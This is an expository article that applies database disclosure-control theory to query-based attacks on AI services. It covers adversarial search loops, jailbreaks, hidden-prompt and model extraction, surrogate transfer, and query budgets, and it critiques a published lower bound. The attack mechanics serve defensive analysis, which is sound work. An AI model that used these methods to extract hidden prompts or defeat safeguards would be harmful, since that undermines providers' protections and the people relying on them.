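# Limiting Adversarial Optimization Through AI Model Interfaces with Statistical Disclosure Control

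## What would database protection have to stop in an AI service?

Statistical disclosure control is a set of methods for publishing useful statistics about a group while hiding the data of the individuals in it. Census bureaus use them for printed tables, and database designers later adapted them for systems that answer questions on demand. In both settings, several answers can together reveal private data that no single answer would.

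An AI service faces a similar problem. Its users send inputs to a model they cannot inspect and get answers back. An attacker can change an input slightly, compare the new answer with the old one, keep the change if it helped, and repeat this until the model makes the desired mistake. This does not require breaking into the system. Whether the database methods would hinder this search depends on how similar the two situations are.

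### Subtracting one permitted answer from another

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) compares the protective methods known at the time. Adam and Wortmann define a statistical database as one that gives users only aggregate figures, such as counts, totals and averages. The person they worry about, whom they call a snooper, has a valid account and asks only questions the system allows. They assume that passwords and access rights work.

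Suppose a firm lets its analysts ask for salary totals, provided that every total covers at least three people. One department looks like this:

| Employee | Joined | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2014 | 41,000 |
| Ben | 2016 | 52,000 |
| Chloe | 2019 | 47,000 |
| Dev | 2023 | 63,000 |

An analyst asks for the department's total salary and gets 203,000, then asks for the total among those who joined before 2020 and gets 140,000. Both queries follow the rule, since the first covers four people and the second covers three. The difference, 63,000, is Dev's exact salary. The analyst only needed to know from outside the database that Dev alone joined after 2020. Adam and Wortmann call this supplementary knowledge, and it is a problem for the database owner, who does not control its source.

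The two queries can have the same wording. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for health benefits and so receives a running count of employees in cancer treatment. If the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer has learned something about that employee by asking the same question twice.

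Raising the minimum group size does not help much. A snooper can add a large group to the query and subtract it afterwards, a method called a tracker. In Adam and Wortmann's hospital example, the snooper counts all female patients, then counts them together with any 42-year-old man who works for a certain company. If the second count is larger by one, there is exactly one such man, and a third count that adds a diagnosis to his description shows whether he has it. This works even when the minimum is close to half the database.

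Adam and Wortmann distinguish exact from partial disclosure. Exact disclosure means that the snooper learns the value itself, as with Dev's 63,000. Partial disclosure means that the snooper can rule a value out, or can estimate it with a variance below a threshold the administrator has set. Partial disclosure is important for AI services because a rough indication is usually enough for an attacker.

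### Four families of defence, and a verdict

The survey sorts the defences into four families: conceptual, query restriction, data perturbation and output perturbation. In the conceptual approach, the designer decides at the design stage which groups are the smallest anyone may ask about, and makes sure that each contains either nobody or at least two people. In 1989, Adam and Wortmann knew of no complete working system built on this approach.

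Query restriction keeps the data exact and controls which questions get an answer. Its methods include the minimum group size, limits on the overlap between queries, merging small groups (partitioning) and blanking risky table cells (cell suppression). Merging and blanking can remove a lot of information. In one study in the survey, hiding all the groups of one removed about half of the information in a table.

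The most capable method in this family is query auditing, in which the system logs each user's queries and uses that history to decide whether to answer the next one. An example with five salaries shows why the log is necessary. Suppose a snooper requests four totals: the first plus the second; the third plus the fourth; the first, third and fifth; and the second, fourth and fifth. No two of these totals share more than one person, so a limit on overlap could allow them all. Yet adding the last two totals and subtracting the first two gives twice the fifth salary. A program called the audit expert represents such combinations as a matrix and denies the query that would isolate one person. Its computation per query grows with the square of the number of people in the database, and it fails when two users pool their answers. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) also points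 out that refusing a query can itself disclose something.

With data perturbation, the owner adds random error to the stored records once, and users query the altered copy. A snooper learns nothing more by repeating a question, because the error never changes. However, the error biases results. If the error in one attribute has the same variance as the attribute itself, the attribute's apparent relation to a second attribute can shrink to half its true strength, and researchers who study such relations would be seriously misled.

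Output perturbation leaves the records unchanged and alters each answer by computing it from a random sample, adding random error, or rounding. If the system draws a new error for every answer (independent noise), a user can recover the true answer by repeating a query many times and averaging the results. Persistent noise is meant to prevent this by tying the error to the query, so that the same question always returns the same wrong answer. But Alvim notes that a user can ask the same question in many forms, and that in a rich enough query language no program can always decide whether two forms mean the same thing.

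Adam and Wortmann concluded that no single method prevented both exact and partial disclosure. They recommended research in the direction of a few perturbation methods that prevented exact disclosure and let the administrator decide how many queries a good estimate should require. They agreed with the statistician Tore Dalenius, who had introduced the term statistical disclosure control, that one could eliminate disclosure only by eliminating statistics. Reconstruction theorems later gave this opinion a mathematical form. Adam and Wortmann measure the security of a database by the number of queries that a snooper needs, and research on attacks through AI services uses the same measure.

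### Optimization through an interface

Take an image classifier that assigns each photograph a label and a score between 0 and 1. It labels a certain photograph "cat" with a score of 0.90. An attacker who wants a different label goes through a loop of four steps:

1. Propose a small change to the picture.
2. Query the service with the changed picture.
3. Compare the new score with the old one.
4. Keep the change if the score fell, and otherwise drop it.

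Say the new score is 0.88. The label is still "cat", but the attacker now knows that the change helped, so they keep it and add another. If the next change raises the score to 0.89, the attacker discards it and tries a different one.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, set this out formally. Let f(x) be the gap between the highest and the second-highest score for input x. For a proposed change u, the attacker computes

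h = f(x + u) − f(x)

and accepts the change when h is negative. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and no theory of how it works. A second approach, which Javeri and colleagues also describe, uses the size of h as well as its sign: the attacker queries several points around one input, estimates the slope of f from the differences, and moves downhill. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) states the whole task as a search under two limits, one on how far the picture may change and one on the number of queries. The attack succeeds if the gap for the original label falls below zero before the queries run out.

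The expression for h has the same form as the calculation that exposed Dev's salary. In both cases, the attacker subtracts one permitted answer from another. Here the difference is an optimization signal, meaning anything in a service's answers that lets an attacker judge whether a change to the input brought the goal nearer. Scores are the most obvious source of this signal, but any part of the interface could provide it. The interface includes everything a user can send or observe, such as text, labels, refusals, and even response time.

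The strength of the signal depends on the kind of access. Score-based access returns numerical scores, as in the example. Label-only access, which most of the literature calls decision-based, returns only the final label, text or decision. Under label-only access, the attacker cannot see the step from 0.90 to 0.88, since both answers read "cat", and has to work near the boundary where the label flips. Score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026). *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need up to tens of thousands of queries, most of them very similar to one another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) gives a lower figure, typically fewer than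 1,000 queries for recent techniques. These figures come from different models and different limits on the permitted change, so the exact numbers are not closely comparable. It is still fairly clear that label-only attacks need more queries than score-based ones, and that hiding the scores leaves the attacker a usable signal.

### What the attacker may be after

An attacker may want to find an input that a model misclassifies, or a prompt that defeats a language model's safeguards and makes it produce material it should refuse. Attackers may also attempt model extraction, which means using a model's answers to copy it or recover its parameters, or try to expose the hidden prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation and does not show to users. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) treats defeating safeguards and exposing hidden prompts as instances of one problem, in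 which an attacker needs fewer queries when each answer reveals more.

The database analogy fits some of these goals better than others. A hidden prompt and a model's parameters, much like Dev's salary, are definite facts that exist before anyone asks about them. A picture that fools a classifier isn't stored anywhere, and the attacker needs to find only one of what may be a great many. Protection designed to keep one value uncertain does not obviously prevent someone from finding any one of many acceptable values. Database methods should therefore work better, at least in theory, against extraction and prompt recovery than against misclassification.

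Some attacks hardly use the interface. An attacker can train their own surrogate model to use in place of the target, search for misleading inputs there, and submit only the finished input to the target. NIST notes that several such attacks don't query the target during preparation. Other attacks don't use optimization. In a case that the taxonomy describes, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, so controls on the optimization signal would have made little difference to them.

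### Three ways to measure a leak

To measure how much a protection method limits an attacker, we need to measure how much an answer reveals. Three ideas recur in this subject, and one example illustrates all three. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Dev earns more than 60,000 and initially considers yes and no equally likely. The system gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4.

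Mutual information is the average amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about a secret. If S is the secret and A the answer, then

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty before the answer and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty after it, both in bits. A fair yes-or-no question carries 1 bit of uncertainty. After an answer that is right three times in four, about 0.81 bits remain, so the answer has leaked about 0.19 bits. A fully truthful answer would leak 1 bit, and a coin toss would leak none. When the answer comes from an AI service, this quantity is the number of bits per query.

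The measure needs care when questions and answers interleave. Alvim showed that the usual treatment fails in systems where secrets and observations alternate and influence each other, and proposed directed information, a variant that counts only the flow from the secret to the observations. For a secret that stays fixed through a session, such as a model's parameters, the mutual information between the secret and the full record of answers is still a valid measure.

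Differential privacy is a guarantee about the worst case. A randomized procedure K satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set T of possible outputs,

Pr[K(x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(x′) ∈ T].

Changing one record alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. In the example, the answer "yes" has probability 0.75 if Dev earns more than 60,000 and 0.25 if not. The factor is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection and noisier answers. Unlike mutual information, the guarantee does not depend on what the attacker believed beforehand. NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy successfully. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official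 guidance on how to judge a vendor's promises.

The guarantee covers a single record, which limits what an AI service can expect from it. Alvim gives the example of a database showing that women in some country live five years longer than men, a general truth about the population that the database exists to reveal. The boundary a classifier draws between cats and dogs is roughly the same kind of truth, because it hardly depends on any single training picture. A model trained with differential privacy could hide every training picture and still show an attacker exactly where the boundary runs. To protect the boundary, a service would have to apply the same mathematics to something other than training records.

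Composition is the rule for how privacy losses add up over many answers. In its simplest version, k independent answers, each with parameter ε, together satisfy differential privacy with parameter kε, because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so the factors e^ε multiply and their exponents add. Suppose the attacker asks the question about Dev eleven times, with a fresh random draw each time. The total ε is then about 12.1, which corresponds to a factor of 3 to the eleventh power, or 177,147. An attacker who goes with the majority of the eleven answers will be right about 97 percent of the time, up from 75 percent with one answer.

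Steinke shows that this simple rule cannot be improved in general, but that its worst case is rare. In the example, the full factor applies only when all eleven answers agree. If the truth is "yes", all eleven answers are "yes" about 4% of the time. Definitions that allow a small probability of failure therefore permit tighter accounting.

The owner of the system can also work backwards, fixing a total ε in advance and dividing it among the answers. This total is called a privacy budget, and the more answers it has to cover, the more noise each one needs. To release one count with a total ε of 1, the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. To release 100 counts under the same total by the simple rule, the owner has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each. That much noise would make a count for a department of four useless, but it would be negligible in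 a count of a million people.

### The methods side by side

Most of the database methods have a recognisable relative among the defences of AI services.

| Database method | What it does | Counterpart in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design | Fixes the smallest groups that users can query | Deciding in advance which outputs the interface offers |
| Minimum group size | Denies totals that cover too few people | None, since each query concerns a single input |
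| Overlap limits and query auditing | Check each query against the user's earlier ones | Stateful detection, which compares each new query with stored earlier ones |
| Partitioning | Merges small groups into larger ones | Coarser labels, such as "dog" in place of the breed |
| Cell suppression | Blanks out risky figures | Label-only access, or refusal of some queries |
| Data perturbation | Adds error to the records once | Persistent noise |
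| Output perturbation by random error | Adds a new error to every answer | Independent noise in scores or inputs |
| Rounding | Reports multiples of a fixed base | Rounded scores |
| Privacy budget | Caps the total loss over all answers | Query budget, a cap on the answers or the total leakage allowed to one user |

The empty place in the second row reflects the main difference between the two settings. A database user wants aggregates, so the owner can blur or withhold Dev's salary and an honest researcher loses little. A user of an AI service wants an accurate answer about one input, such as a photograph, a contract or a line of code. Error in that answer cannot average out across other records, and an attacker asks for exactly the same thing as every other user.

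Attackers need more precise scores than ordinary users do. Someone who wants to know what is in a photograph will rarely care whether the score is 0.90 or 0.88, but the attacker's method depends on such small differences. The defence that Javeri and colleagues propose leaves the top label unchanged and shifts the scores by a bounded amount, so that small changes in the scores lead the attacker in the wrong direction.

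## How much does one answer tell an attacker?

Suppose an attacker knows that Dev's salary is a whole number of thousands from 1 to 64, and that the system answers yes-or-no questions truthfully. Asking "Is it more than 32?" halves the range, and each further question can halve it again, so six questions are enough to find the salary. Five are too few because they allow only 32 different combinations of answers, so some of the 64 salaries would produce the same answers and the attacker could not tell them apart.

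The same count applies to any interface. If each answer has m possible values, n answers can form at most mⁿ different records. To tell apart M equally likely possibilities, the attacker needs mⁿ to be at least M, which means

n ≥ log₂ M / log₂ m.

The numerator is the attacker's uncertainty in bits, and the denominator is the maximum number of bits one answer can carry. An answer of "allowed" or "refused" carries at most 1 bit, one of ten labels at most 3.3 bits, and a score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places at most 6.7 bits. For text, the maximum is too high to be useful. A reply of 100 tokens, the word fragments from which language models build text, could carry about 1,560 bits from a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary.

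Most of the variation in a text has nothing to do with what the attacker wants to know, so the actual leak is far smaller. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, replaces the ceiling with mutual information and allows the attacker some errors. It follows from the form given by Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, that an attacker who may be wrong with probability ε, and who learns at most I bits from each answer, needs

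n ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ M − 1) / I.

When M is large and ε is small, the bound is roughly the uncertainty divided by the bits per query. For Dev's salary, with no errors allowed and 1 bit per answer, it gives a minimum of five queries, one fewer than the attacker needs.

Attackers choose each query in light of earlier answers, which makes I harder to measure. For example, suppose one of sixteen drawers contains a slip with a 20-bit code. The attacker can ask which drawer holds the slip, which yields 4 bits, or open a drawer. Opening a drawer at the start yields only 1.6 bits on average, because fifteen of the sixteen are empty, but opening the right drawer after learning which one it is yields 20 bits. The two queries together leak 24 bits, although neither would leak more than 4 on average as the first query. Scarlett and Cevher warn that earlier answers change the probabilities that apply to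 later queries. A safe calculation has to use the largest leak that any query could cause at any stage of the attack.

### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

*Bits Leaked per Query*, by Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin, applies this accounting to language models. It treats the dialogue between attacker and model as a noisy communication channel. T is the property the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds or what a hidden prompt contains. Z is everything the attacker can observe after one query. The leak per query is the mutual information between Z and T, measured in bits.

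Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three models of the OLMo 2 family and two of the Llama 4 family. On all seven, they tried to defeat the safeguards. On the five OLMo and Llama models, they also tried to expose hidden prompts and to recover articles that they had previously removed from the models by unlearning, a technique meant to make a model forget part of its training data. They compared four levels of disclosure:

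- the text of the answer alone
- the text with logits, the numerical scores behind the choice of each token
- the text with the model's visible reasoning
- the text with both

Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries. Attacks needed about a thousand queries with the text alone, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with visible reasoning.

Some of the attacks were adaptive, meaning they revised each query based on the earlier answers. Others only rephrased the same request until it worked or the queries ran out. For each model, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of the leak. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leak halves the number of queries. The slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the others, so attackers who ignored the answers gained little or nothing from a larger leak.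 This is good evidence that adaptive attacks are fast because of what the interface discloses.

The absolute figures are less certain than the slopes. According to the paper, logits or visible reasoning add about half a bit per query. If the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the leak, a drop from 1,000 queries to 30 means the leak grew about 33-fold. The text alone would then have leaked only about 0.015 bits per query, and the added half bit would account for nearly the whole leak. The paper's conclusion also mentions a fall from "thousands of queries", which an experiment with a cap of 2,000 could hardly have measured. The abstract's figure of about a thousand fits the design better.

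To estimate the leak, Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model on the observed signals, using three methods that each give a lower bound on the mutual information, and took the highest bound. They describe this choice as conservative, but for a provider it is the opposite, because if the true leak is larger than the estimate, an attacker needs fewer queries than calculated. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI, acknowledges that the estimates are approximations and that response times and caching can leak further information.

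Kaneko and Baldwin varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, and found that less random output leaked less. Database designers would expect the opposite, because they add randomness to protect secrets. A possible reason is that a language model's randomness shows the attacker a wider range of what the model might do, rather than hiding the true answer behind an error.

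### An error in the lower bound

The theorem at the centre of *Bits Leaked per Query* states that an attacker who tolerates an error probability of ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the largest leak that a single query can cause. This cannot be right in general. Suppose the target is one bit, with yes and no equally likely, and the service reveals it truthfully. Then I is 1 bit and one query settles the matter with no error at all. Yet for an error of 1 in 1,024 the theorem requires ten queries, and as the permitted error approaches zero, the required number grows without limit.

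The mistake is in the last step of the proof. For a one-bit target, Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that can remain if the attacker is wrong with probability ε:

H(T) − N·I ≤ h(ε),

where h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The proof then replaces h(ε) with log₂(1/ε), which is larger when ε is below one half. This is legitimate, and it gives

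N·I ≥ H(T) − log₂(1/ε).

The paper concludes instead that N·I ≥ log₂(1/ε). The initial uncertainty H(T) has disappeared, and the remaining term has changed its sign. If we keep h(ε), the bound that does hold for a fair one-bit target is

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I.

Scarlett and Cevher recommend this form of Fano's inequality for one-bit targets, where the usual simplification gives no useful bound. If the answer is truthful, an error of 1 in 1,024 requires at least 0.99 queries, which rounds up to one. The bound never exceeds 1/I, however small the error.

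The theorem also fails when answers are noisy. In the earlier question of whether Dev earns more than 60,000, each answer is right three times in four and leaks 0.19 bits. If the attacker repeats the question, with a fresh random draw each time, until one answer leads the other by three, the leading answer is wrong 1 time in 28.

| For an error of 1 in 28 | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Minimum according to the theorem, log₂(1/ε) / I | 25.5 |
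| Minimum according to the corrected bound, (1 − h(ε)) / I | 4.1 |
| Average that this attacker needs | 5.6 |

An attacker usually learns the fact after five or six answers, but a provider who relied on the theorem would think it was safe for 25.

*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) examines how many independent samples are needed to decide between two possibilities. If both are equally likely at the start and a single sample does not separate them too well, the number grows in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the probability of error. A majority vote over Dev's noisy answers has an error of 3.4 percent with 11 answers and 0.34 percent with 25, so a tenfold reduction takes about 14 more answers. The extra answers are needed because of the noise. The result does not cover truthful answers, because a single one separates the two possibilities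 completely.

For targets with very many possible values, such as a hidden prompt, the stated formula is true but far too weak. The general bound from the start of this section applies, with (1 − ε) log₂ M − 1 in the numerator. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive this bound and note that it implies their formula whenever the numerator is at least log₂(1/ε). For a hidden prompt with 1,000 bits of uncertainty, a leak of 0.5 bits per query and a permitted error of 1 percent, the formula gives a minimum of 14 queries, and the general bound gives 1,978. The formula holds here only because its minimum is so low, and the permitted error barely affects the true minimum. The paper's extension to continuous targets, such as a number within a range, has a similar flaw. With the range and the required precision fixed, its own inequality approaches a constant as the error shrinks, instead of growing like log₂(1/ε).

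*Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, adopts the formula to convert the rate at which an attack's error falls into bits per query. This conversion is unsafe because one truthful answer about a one-bit fact reduces the error to zero while leaking exactly 1 bit.

The slopes still support an inverse relation between queries and leakage. At a fixed level of error, log₂(1/ε) and the numerator of the correct bound are both constant, so either formula predicts a slope of −1. The experiments therefore don't test which numerator is correct.

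### Inferring a fact and searching for an input

Many attackers look for one input that works, and a bound on inference may not describe that search. This seems to apply even to the experiments on hidden prompts. The leak Kaneko and Baldwin estimated is the number of bits a signal carries about whether the attack succeeded. A few dozen queries at half a bit each come to perhaps 20 bits, far too few to spell out a paragraph. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin counted an attack as successful only if the recovered text closely matched the original.

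The likely explanation is that most replies reveal almost nothing of the prompt and one reply reveals nearly all of it. If so, the attacker is searching for the right request, and the bits measure progress in that search. The October 2025 version of *Bits Leaked per Query* is not entirely clear on this point. It assumes that each query has its own independent target, which describes a series of separate tries, but its theorem treats the target as one fixed unknown.

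If a share p of all inputs succeeds, an attacker searching blindly, by picking inputs at random, needs 1/p tries on average to find one that works. To keep the chance of finding none below ε, the attacker needs about ln(1/ε)/p tries. When one input in a thousand works, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average and about 4,600 for a 99 percent chance of success.

*ORIE 4742*, a university course on information theory, illustrates the difference with a game. One player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares, and the other fires at one square per round. The first miss yields 0.0227 bits, and 32 misses together yield 1 bit. If the 49th shot hits, it yields 4 bits, bringing the total to 6. The game has as many squares as Dev had possible salaries, and each answer is again yes or no. But the attacker needed only six questions to find the salary because each could halve the remaining range, while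 the player can test only one square at a time and may need 63 shots to locate the submarine.

An attacker who needs any one of many acceptable results has less uncertainty to resolve than one who needs a particular value. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers that covers this case. If each possible guess has at most probability p of being acceptable before the first query, the uncertainty in the numerator is log₂(1/p). For p equal to one in a million, this is about 20 bits. An attacker who gets a full, useful bit from every answer might succeed in about 20 queries, while one who learns only whether each random try worked would need about a million.

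Score-based access brings the attacker closer to the smaller number of tries, because the scores show whether a failed attempt was nearer to success than the last one. Hiding this signal pushes the attacker towards the larger number but not beyond it. If one input in a hundred works, an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts still needs only 100 tries on average. p depends on how robust the model is, and rounding the scores or adding noise to them does not make successful inputs rarer.

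A provider also cannot work out how many queries a search will take from the number of bits in the first answer. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove this for a search by a defender who suspects that a classifier contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes it return a label someone else has chosen. The defender sees only labels and needs to find any trigger that works often enough.

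Hwang and Seok constructed two families of possible classifiers, FAST and SLOW. For every query, the various labels are equally common in both families, so the first answer carries the same number of bits. In FAST, successive queries divide the remaining possibilities in different ways, as the questions about Dev's salary did. In SLOW, an unlucky defender rules out only one possibility at a time. These are the smallest numbers of queries that guarantee success:

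| Possible classifiers | FAST, labels visible | SLOW, labels visible | Only success or failure visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

For these three sizes, Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to follow the design, and all 6,048 responses they checked did. In theory, the gap widens quickly. With about 1.6 million possible classifiers, FAST needs 20 queries and SLOW needs 524,287. The gap still grows this way if a fixed probability of failure is allowed.

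The families are artificial, so they don't show how often real models behave like one or the other, but they do show that families with the same initial leak can require very different numbers of queries. The last column is more encouraging for a provider, because both families reduce to the submarine game when the answer reveals only success or failure. FAST takes few queries because its answers reveal which wrong label was chosen, and an honest user might not miss that information. In a variant where every classifier has two working triggers, the minimum number of queries with success-or-failure answers falls from one less than the number of classifiers to one less than half that number, which is about what we would expect from 1/p when p doubles.

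### What the attacker knows before the first query

So far, the attacker has started with only a list of possibilities. Suppose Dev's employer publishes a pay scale with eight steps. The attacker's uncertainty about Dev's salary drops from 6 bits to 3, so three questions are now enough, even though the system answering them has not changed. An interface defence can reduce the bits revealed per query, but it cannot control how much the attacker already knows.

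For an AI service, the most useful side knowledge is often another model. The attacker may train this surrogate, download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, or build one from the target's own answers through model extraction, which has recovered parameters even from a production model. If the surrogate resembles the target, an input that works on one has a better chance of working on the other, an effect known as transfer. In a search, this raises p. Suppose one random input in a million fools the target, but one in five inputs prepared on the surrogate does. The average number of queries then falls from a million to five, with no change in what each answer discloses.

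In research on language models, *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacker on offline models and reports only the queries used afterwards to produce each finished example. This is the relevant count for a provider, who can see and limit only the queries that reach the service. However, it doesn't show how well the training would transfer to an unfamiliar model. That depends on how similar the model is to the surrogate models used in training, and a provider usually can't know which surrogates an attacker has.

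How well a query limit protects a secret depends on what the attacker already knows. MBZUAI suggests that providers treat safety as a budget, in which N queries per hour at I bits each limit the attacker's progress to N·I bits per hour. Suppose a service allows a user 1,000 queries in total and leaks 0.01 bits per query, or 10 bits altogether. That seems too little to reveal a secret with 20 bits of uncertainty. But if side knowledge has narrowed the secret to 256 candidates, only 8 bits of uncertainty remain, which is within the 10 bits the service can leak.

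Even if the attacker has no side knowledge, the 10 bits are an average. A service that reveals the whole secret half of the time, and nothing otherwise, also leaks 10 bits on average, but its attackers succeed at least half of the time. For firm protection, the budget would have to be far below the attacker's remaining uncertainty, which the provider can only guess.

Database theorists met the same obstacle. In 1977, Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010) that no useful database can achieve a natural formal version of this goal. The reason is auxiliary information, which Adam and Wortmann call supplementary knowledge. It can come from newspapers, medical studies or labour statistics.

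In the standard example, a woman keeps her exact height secret, but an attacker has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average woman in her country. The attacker can then work out her height from a database that publishes average heights. This works even if she is not in the database, since the average would be practically the same without her. Dwork and Naor show that a variant of their result applies to people whose records are not in the database. AI providers are in a comparable position, since a company that discloses very little about its own model may still be exposed by a similar model that someone else has published.

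The example also shows that side knowledge can affect both halves of the calculation. Most readers learn almost nothing about one particular woman from the average height of a population, but an attacker who has heard the remark learns her exact height. The number of bits an answer reveals therefore depends on who reads it, and a provider cannot calculate it from the interface alone. An attacker with a close surrogate might learn a lot from a change in score that would be meaningless to anyone else. The small model that Kaneko and Baldwin used to estimate leakage had no access to a surrogate of the target, so its estimates may be too low for such an attacker.

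*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* lists auxiliary information among the resources that a full description of an attack must include. By that standard, a claim that an attack needs a thousand queries is incomplete unless it also specifies which models the attacker could practise on.

Dwork and Naor responded by arguing for differential privacy, a more modest promise that limits only what a person's own record adds to what an attacker can learn. A comparable promise for an AI service would limit how much its answers add to what an attacker can already do with a surrogate. To check this, a provider would have to run the same attack with and without access to the service, giving the attacker a good surrogate both times.

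## What do the trade-off theorems predict?

Adam and Wortmann wanted each administrator to decide how many queries an attacker should need to make a good estimate, but they had no general rule for how much error the answers would need. Dinur and Nissim found one in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their theorem and its successors relate how much an attacker can learn to the number of answers and the error in each. These theorems are about databases, so a provider has to check whether their assumptions hold for an AI service.

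### Rebuilding a database from noisy totals

Dinur and Nissim model a database as n secret bits, one per person. A 1 might mean that the person has a certain disease. Each query selects a subset of the people, and the true answer is the number of ones among them. The system may alter its answers in any way that keeps each within E of the true answer.

Suppose the database covers 10,000 people, half of whom have a 1, and E is 5. The attacker sends 20,000 queries, each about a subset chosen by tossing a coin for every person. The true answers are close to 2,500, so an error of 5 is about 0.2 percent.

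Suppose a candidate, meaning a complete guess at all 10,000 bits, is wrong about 1,000 people. For a random subset, the total it implies typically differs from the true total by about 16 (half the square root of 1,000), and the difference is above 10 in more than half of all queries. In those queries, the system's answer is within 5 of the true total and therefore more than 5 away from the candidate's total, so the attacker can rule the candidate out. The chance that this candidate fits all 20,000 answers is less than 1 in 2^20,000, and candidates with more mistakes are even less likely to fit. Since there are only 2^10,000 candidates in all, it is practically certain that any candidate that fits all the answers is right about more than 90 percent of the people.

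No computer could check 2^10,000 candidates. Dinur and Nissim's practical version lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities) to find values that fit the answers, and rounds them to 0 or 1. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that this takes a number of queries proportional to n, and that the number of wrong bits grows no faster than the square of E. The guarantee therefore stops being useful when E is about √n, which is 100 in this example.

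A rough calculation shows why the limit exists. In the example, the true answers vary around 2,500 with a standard deviation of 35. A system that always answered 2,500 would be within 35 of the truth about two times in three, and would reveal only that half of the bits are ones. Much more accurate answers have to depend on who has a 1.

The result holds whether the error comes from independent noise, persistent noise or rounding, as long as the answers stay within E of the truth. Persistent noise prevents a snooper from averaging out the error by repeating one question, but this attacker asks 20,000 different questions. Giving a few wildly wrong answers doesn't prevent reconstruction either. According to Cohen and colleagues, reconstruction is possible even if only 51 percent of the answers are accurate, and a fast method exists if at least 75 percent are.

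Larger errors stop the fast attack, but they do not guarantee privacy. If every answer may be off by up to 5 percent of n, an attacker can still recover 80 percent of the bits, but needs 2ⁿ queries. Cohen and colleagues also describe a system that discards a random half of its records and answers from the rest. No attacker can reconstruct the discarded half, but the system may expose everyone in the other half. Reconstruction has also worked in practice. Members of the same group attacked Diffix, a family of commercial systems that added less noise than the theorem suggests is necessary. A larger reconstruction by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

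Dinur and Nissim's model would fit a very simple AI service, such as a spam filter that gives each of n words 0 or 1 point and reports the total for a message. The secret bits are the filter's parameters, each message picks out a subset of the words, and the score is a subset sum. Applied to model extraction, the theorem says that a number of queries proportional to the number of parameters will recover almost all of them, unless the scores are wrong by something like √n. Neural networks don't add up their inputs this simply, so the theorem gives no figure for them. Like other results about protecting stored facts, it also doesn't directly apply to the search for a misclassified picture.

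### The square-root law

A provider may want a stronger promise than protection from reconstruction, such as a total ε that covers all the answers an attacker collects. By the simple composition rule, eleven answers to the question about Dev have a total ε of 12.1. But each answer has a one in four chance of being wrong. On a logarithmic scale, a right answer adds 1.1 to the evidence for the correct conclusion and a wrong one subtracts 1.1, so the average gain is 0.55 per answer, or about 6 for all eleven.

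Steinke shows how much this cancelling saves. If an answer has parameter ε, its average privacy loss is at most ε²/2, and the standard deviation of the loss is at most ε. Over k answers, the averages add up to kε²/2, while the random variation grows only with the square root of k, as in a random walk. This leads to the advanced composition theorem. For any small failure probability δ, k answers together have a total of at most

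ε_total = kε²/2 + ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)).

With an ε of 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, 1,000 answers have a total ε of about 21.6, compared with 100 under the simple rule. The theorem also holds when the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, as an optimizing attacker does.

If the system fixes the total in advance, the noise in each answer has to grow with √k, which is the square-root law. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in each count for a total ε of 1, with δ again one in a million for advanced composition.

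| Number of counts | Simple rule | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 141 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 14,142 | 757 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414,214 | 7,566 |

For up to 28 counts, the simple rule requires less noise than advanced composition. Under advanced composition, a hundred times as many counts require ten times as much noise.

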